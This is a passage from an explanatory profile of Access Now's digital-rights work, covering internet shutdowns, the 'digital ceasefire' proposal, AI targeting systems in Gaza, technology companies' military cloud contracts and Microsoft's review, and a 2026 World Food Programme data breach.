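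The attackers used spear-phishing, in which a hacker messages a particular person while posing as someone trustworthy to get a password or other access. The Helpline described the campaign as "hack-for-hire", meaning that a client pays outside hackers to break into someone's accounts. Such a client doesn't need an expensive tool like Pegasus and is harder to identify, since evidence that leads to the hackers may not show who paid them. The choice of two government critics as targets suggests a political motive but doesn't prove who ordered the attacks.

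Access Now also pressures companies that supply surveillance and censorship technology. In February 2026 it joined other groups in questioning AppLogic Networks, formerly Sandvine, over abuses in Egypt. The US Commerce Department had removed the company from its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms. The groups asked AppLogic for evidence of the reforms it had announced.

### Counting internet shutdowns

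Access Now has run #KeepItOn, an international campaign against internet shutdowns, since 2016. Each year, it and the campaign's coalition publish a count of shutdowns by governments and "other actors". The counts are minimums because they include only cases the coalition has documented.

The coalition counted 37 shutdowns in 11 MENA countries in 2022, 41 in 17 countries in 2024 and at least 52 in 15 countries in 2025, about a sixth of the 313 it recorded worldwide that year. Affected countries in the region had more shutdowns on average in 2025 than in 2024.

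These totals count shutdowns but don't measure how long they lasted or how many people they affected. A single country can account for much of the total, as Iran did in 2022 with 18 of the 37. Some shutdowns are unrelated to protest or war. Governments across the region cut the internet during school exams, and Access Now published a report card on the practice in October 2026.

Conflict accounts for a large share of shutdowns worldwide. *Toward a Digital Ceasefire?*, Dewan's (2026) summary of a session Access Now held at the Paris Peace Forum, reports that the organization recorded 114 conflict-related shutdowns in 14 countries in 2025, its highest figure yet. Seventy of them coincided with grave human rights abuses.

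#### Gaza and the harm to civilians

Gaza's connection was fragile before the war because its only fibre link to the world ran through Israel, as Fatafta had shown in her 7amleh study. In June 2025 Access Now called on Israel and "all relevant actors" to restore full internet and phone service there. Dewan reports that the war had destroyed 74% of Gaza's telecommunications infrastructure and left most people with 2G mobile service. The 74% figure does not show how much of the damage was a deliberate attempt to cut people off, which is what "shutdown" normally means.

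In December 2025, Access Now published *Internet shutdowns in armed conflict: a typology of harms*, on what shutdowns do to civilians in wartime. Dewan describes several such harms. In Myanmar, the military cut internet and phone lines while it bombed nearby villages, so residents could not warn each other or arrange shelter. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a shutdown during a rebel offensive severely reduced the UN's ability to deliver aid. In Iran, a long shutdown in early 2026 made it harder to verify thousands of reported killings.

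### The digital ceasefire proposal

Access Now's main proposal for such conflicts is a "digital ceasefire". In a joint statement on Gaza in October 2023, Access Now (2023) and other groups used the term only to demand an end to online attacks on Palestinians around the world. By January 2025 Access Now was also using it to call for the return of communications in Gaza. Giulio Coppi, the organisation's senior humanitarian officer, leads the project. Fatafta's profile lists several of the project's publications, but they are not her own essays.

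In June 2025 Access Now published a draft definition, written with outside experts, under which the parties to a war would agree to stop their forces' "acts of violence against ICT [information and communications technology] infrastructure or through cyber activities". They could also promise to prevent and monitor similar attacks, including by third parties. Access Now argued that existing ceasefires rarely cover digital attacks, whose effects can outlast the fighting, and that defining a breach precisely would make it easier to hold the parties responsible. It also warned against treating the whole internet as a battlefield, since armies could use that idea to justify controlling it.

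The draft suits Gaza, where much of the network is in ruins, better than it suits cases where a government orders phone companies to switch off service, because such an order is not obviously an "act of violence". At the Paris session in October 2025, Access Now presented a broader version that covered "all digital hostilities". Most of the experts there agreed that a digital ceasefire should also protect people's access to the internet. But the broader wording was less precise than Access Now had wanted in June.

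Dewan records several practical objections from the session:

- Investigators can take months or years to establish who carried out a cyberattack, which makes a breach hard to prove while a ceasefire is still in force.
- Many attackers are criminals or volunteer hackers who never sit at the negotiating table.
- A ban on inflammatory social media posts could restrict free expression.
- People in war zones want the bombing to stop first, and negotiators in a hurry are unlikely to add a complex technical subject.

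The participants also disagreed about where the rules should go. If they were part of the main ceasefire, one side could use a cyberattack as an excuse to start shooting again. A separate agreement would avoid this if both sides accepted that violating it did not end the ceasefire, and vice versa, but it would take far more diplomatic work. The participants thought an annex to an existing agreement was more likely. The session contributed to a handbook for mediators by the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, due in 2026.

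## The Gaza war, AI targeting and technology companies

Fatafta's first work on the war that began in October 2023 dealt with internet blackouts in Gaza and Meta's removal of Palestinian posts. In spring 2024 she began addressing the Israeli military's use of AI, after +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, reported on software that proposes people and buildings in Gaza as targets. Her 2018 study for 7amleh had described an Israeli program that searched Facebook posts for likely attackers, but that program usually led to arrests.

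### Lavender, The Gospel and Where's Daddy?

+972 reported on three AI targeting systems that draw on surveillance data. Lavender rates how likely a Palestinian is to belong to Hamas and generates lists of people to kill. The Gospel proposes buildings and other infrastructure as targets. Where's Daddy? tracks people already on a list so that the army can bomb them when they enter their family homes. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examines all three and a tool that tracks mobile phones to monitor evacuations.

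Access Now's *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence* (2024) relies on +972 for its account of how soldiers used Lavender. The system was wrong about a person's links to Hamas in about 10% of cases. Its training data included civilian employees of the Hamas government, so it could flag police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives. The army still let soldiers adopt a list from Lavender "as if it were a human decision". They only had to check that the target was male, which took about 20 seconds.

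The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. +972's sources were anonymous intelligence officers, so outsiders cannot confirm how long the reviews took. The military described its rules for these reviews, while the officers described what they did in practice, so the two accounts conflict less on this point than they seem to. The 10% figure leaves out anyone killed next to a correctly identified militant, and bombing people at home made such deaths likely.

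Access Now compared the systems to predictive policing, in which software estimates who will commit a crime. It argued that better accuracy would not make them acceptable, since a system that works as intended still reduces people to data points and speeds up the bombing. It asked governments to ban target generation outright. Fatafta called for the same ban in a May 2024 interview with the Italian newspaper il manifesto, where she predicted that the technology Israel used in Gaza "will not stay there".

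### Google and the October 2024 post

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing. On 16 May 2024 Access Now wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to ask how the Israeli authorities used these services and what the company had done to prevent harm. In Access Now's *Hey Google*, Fatafta said the company could no longer continue "business as usual" with the Israeli government. Google did not answer the letter.

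That October, Access Now widened the criticism to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in *Big Tech and the risk of genocide in Gaza*, a post that Fatafta's staff profile lists among her work. Most of its evidence comes from the press. The New York Times had reported that Israeli officers used Google Photos to recognise faces in Gaza. +972 had reported that Amazon stored surveillance data for Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate and that its services sometimes helped the army confirm airstrike targets. Lavender also reportedly used data on WhatsApp group membership.

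The companies' replies covered only part of this. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, denied giving users' data to the Israeli government. Access Now accepted that this might be true but objected that Meta had shown no steps to keep others from exploiting the data. Google said that Nimbus was not aimed at sensitive or classified work, or at military work related to weapons or intelligence. This describes the contract's purpose but does not rule out military use. The Google Photos case does not contradict Google's statement, because anyone can use that consumer product without a Nimbus contract. The post quotes only general human rights commitments from Amazon.

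Access Now then argued that the companies might be complicit in Israeli crimes. It cited a legal opinion, commissioned by Al-Haq and the Dutch research group SOMO, that a company can be complicit without wanting to cause harm if it takes part intentionally and knows that harm is foreseeable. Access Now said the International Court of Justice's January 2024 order that Israel prevent genocide in Gaza had put the companies on notice. It told them to observe an arms embargo, investigate their own role and leave the market if they could not reduce the harm.

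Israel rejects the charge of genocide and says it is fighting Hamas in self-defence. In its order, the court recognised that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, but it did not decide whether Israel was committing genocide.

### The brief of October 2025

In mid-2025 Fatafta presented much of her later argument in Mexico City, at a live recording of an episode about AI in Gaza for the technology podcast Computer Says Maybe. The host, Alix Dunn, said that other events on technology and human rights had pushed the subject out. Fatafta argued that the companies acted out of "political affinity" with Israel as well as for profit, and that Gaza was a preview of future wars.

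She set out the full case, which has four main premises, in *AI for War*, a brief that Al-Shabaka published on 26 October 2025.

#### AI generates targets at scale

Fatafta writes that Israel first used AI to produce targets in its May 2021 bombardment of Gaza, and that in the first days of the 2023 war its forces reportedly relied on such systems almost entirely. Commanders told soldiers to feed in as many targets as possible. She adds that soldiers checked only the sex of the people on Lavender's list, and concludes that this made all Palestinian males, including children, legitimate targets.

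The conclusion doesn't follow, because the soldiers made this check on people whom Lavender had already selected. +972's reporting supports the narrower but still very serious claim that human review could catch few of the system's mistakes. Fatafta also leaves out the military's statement that analysts examine each target.

#### The systems depend on commercial technology

Fatafta's best-known figures concern Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. She writes that the Israeli military's average monthly use rose by 60% in the first six months of the war, while its use of Azure's machine-learning tools rose 64-fold. Both figures come from leaked documents. Access Now's *Microsoft must come clean on its role in Israel’s war on Gaza* specifies that the 60% rise was in cloud storage, compared with the previous four months, and that the 64-fold rise was between September 2023 and March 2024. The figures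 don't include absolute amounts, so low initial use could explain part of the increase. They also don't show what the military used the tools for.

Other reporting gives better evidence of what the Israeli military used cloud services for. Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then checked the results against its own targeting systems. In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's central computing unit, publicly confirmed that the army relied on commercial providers. She said it had turned to civilian clouds after running out of capacity at the start of the ground invasion, and described its cloud infrastructure "as a weapon for all intents and purposes".

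Fatafta also lists direct help from technology companies. The Israeli defence ministry reportedly bought about 19,000 hours of engineering and consulting from Microsoft for around $10 million, and Google set up a team of Israelis with security clearances to receive secret information from the government.

Fatafta's claim that Project Nimbus is "central" to Israel's AI warfare is harder to support. She states the contract's value correctly and reports that Google agreed in March 2024 to build the defence ministry its own secure entry point to the company's cloud. That deal makes it difficult to describe Google's work for Israel as purely civilian, but it does not show what the ministry ran on the cloud. She concedes that many technical details are secret. Her evidence links the companies more firmly to the data used for targeting than to the operation of Lavender itself.

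#### Supplying it may be complicity

Fatafta concludes from this that the companies are "actively facilitating and aiding" violations of international law. She relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies in conflict zones should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance. But the principles are not binding, and criminal liability is harder to establish. The legal opinion that Access Now cited in 2024 required only knowledge of foreseeable harm, while the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires that a person who aids a crime do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it.

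Fatafta's point about political affinity could matter here because it concerns motive. Her clearest example is Palantir, an American data analytics company that openly supported Israel and signed a partnership with its defence ministry. But supporting a government's war does not prove a wish to help it commit crimes. Fatafta expects prosecutors of technology executives to face problems of evidence, intent and jurisdiction.

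#### The law leaves a gap

No binding treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. Cloud services and language models, which have both civilian and military uses, are regulated even less. The ICC can try people but not companies. Fatafta's strongest example of these gaps is the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, which does not cover national defence. Israel signed it while reports of Israeli AI targeting were appearing.

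She adds that companies have been dropping their own limits, citing Google and OpenAI in early 2025. Google did so then, but OpenAI had already removed its ban on military uses in January 2024. The mistake does not affect her point that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it likes. The gap mainly concerns suppliers, because the laws of war already bind an army whatever software it uses.

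#### Recommendations

Fatafta addresses five recommendations to governments, regulators, rights groups and civil society:

- Make financial, research and trade partnerships with Israel's military and surveillance sectors transparent.
- Divest from companies complicit in war crimes and systematic abuses, and impose sanctions on them.
- Bring strategic lawsuits against companies that aid atrocity crimes.
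- Build alliances between civil society, lawyers and technology workers to expose and disrupt military contracts.
- Adopt binding regulation of military AI.

The first recommendation resembles her earlier demand that the PA disclose its contracts. She supports it with figures on the Israeli technology industry, which gets about 91% of its funding from the private sector and roughly 80% of its venture capital from abroad, so foreign investors have real influence. The last is the least developed, because she doesn't say what the rules should prohibit.

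### Microsoft's review and the joint letters

In May 2025, before the brief appeared, Microsoft (2025) began to answer these charges. It said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing millions of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Sources in the unit said it had used the calls to find bombing targets in Gaza and to blackmail or detain people in the West Bank.

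Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September the company announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled some of the defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. In her brief, Fatafta calls this an admission that Microsoft's technology was complicit in prohibited surveillance. Microsoft did not admit complicity. Its September finding was about surveillance, whereas its May denial had been about targeting and harm.

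The day after the suspension, Access Now, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, 7amleh, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sent Microsoft a joint letter, which they published on 10 October. The groups asked Microsoft to publish its findings in full, end any business that contributed to grave abuses and compensate the Palestinians affected. They also questioned the choice of Covington, which had worked on the earlier review that found nothing. In Access Now's *Human rights groups demand answers from Microsoft on its role*, Fatafta accused the company of helping to build "a brutal architecture of surveillance and control".

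The groups expected a reply by the end of October 2025. They had not received one when they published a second joint letter on 18 May 2026, this time without Human Rights Watch. The new letter listed several more military units that reportedly used Azure, and an app through which Palestinians apply for Israeli permits. In Access Now's announcement of the letter, Fatafta called Microsoft's action "commendable" but incomplete, because the company had finished its review without releasing the results.

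Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June, as Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in the Guardian. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms the September findings and promises stricter checks before national security contracts, closer oversight of staff with foreign security clearances, and new ways for employees to raise concerns. It does not mention the joint letters, name the disabled services or offer compensation. Microsoft still supplies the defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

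The investigators reviewed only Microsoft's own business records and did not open the ministry's files, a limit the company said protected customers' privacy. So they could establish that the ministry stored data in the Netherlands and used AI services, but not what the recordings contained or whether they had helped to choose targets. The suspension may not have ended the surveillance, because Microsoft cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

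EFF gave Microsoft more credit than Fatafta did. It saw the reported departure of the company's Israel chief as a further step towards accountability, although Microsoft had not explained the connection. It also asked why Google and Amazon could not do as much.

### The joint statement on AI in warfare

In June 2026 the campaign expanded beyond Israel. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran earlier that year, and NBC had reported that the American military's Maven targeting system and Anthropic's language model Claude helped support the strikes. Fatafta told Computer Says Maybe that the immediate trigger for widening the campaign was a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of the company's models. She thought some people had been too quick to treat Anthropic as the hero.

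Access Now and Amnesty International wrote the *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, published on 15 June, the first day of a UN exchange on military AI. Its signatories are 137 organisations and 165 individuals, including dozens of employees of Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. In the accompanying press release, Fatafta called AI "the new gunpowder".

The signatories want companies to refuse contracts with armed forces that may be violating international law. They also want companies not to supply AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and to withhold AI for other military decisions until there is real accountability and human control. They call on states to stop using AI in targeting and to disclose how they use it now. These demands are much more specific than the call for binding regulation in Fatafta's brief.

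They reject the usual compromise of a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each attack. They argue that AI proposes targets so quickly that approval becomes a rubber stamp, as +972's sources said it had with Lavender. Supporters of military AI reply that it makes attacks more precise and easier to keep within the law. Fatafta answers that it sped up the killing in Gaza. The 20-second checks are good evidence that human approval can be meaningless, but they resulted from one army's choices, and a slower procedure might work better. The statement only partly allows for this, by saying that no fix works "at present".

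On the podcast, Fatafta said companies should not enter into military contracts "full stop". The written demand is narrower and concerns forces that may be breaking the law. She also said that companies have very little power over a government client once they have signed. Microsoft's suspension of services is a limited counterexample, and EFF had drawn the opposite lesson from it a few weeks earlier. Fatafta's view explains why the statement concentrates on refusing contracts in the first place.

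Amnesty International also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their policies on military use. Only OpenAI had replied by the time the statement came out.

### The World Food Programme breach

Two days later Access Now and its partners extended the same concern about surveillance data to a humanitarian agency, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP). On 14 May 2026 hackers had broken into an app that people in Gaza use to register for WFP food and cash aid, exposing the names, ID numbers and locations of 600,000 households. WFP told those affected 17 days later, through the messaging app Telegram.

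Access Now's joint statement *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* argued that the exposed data was exactly the kind that feeds targeting in Gaza, and that hungry people cannot freely consent to giving it up. The news site The New Humanitarian reported that an outside expert had warned WFP about weaknesses in the system two days before the breach. ICTJ's *Data of 600,000 Gaza Households Exposed in WFP Cyber-Attack* (2026) reported that WFP said it knew of no misuse of the data and that no one had claimed responsibility.

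There is no public evidence that the Israeli military obtained the data. It already manages the Palestinian population registry, so names and ID numbers would add little to what it has. The locations would be more useful, because displaced families had to update theirs each time they moved.

The groups called for an independent investigation, for the app to stay offline until WFP had assessed its risks, and for donors to pay for security audits. They also insisted that these steps should not delay aid. Avoiding delays will be difficult, since more than two million people had registered through the app and WFP says it has sped up its response.
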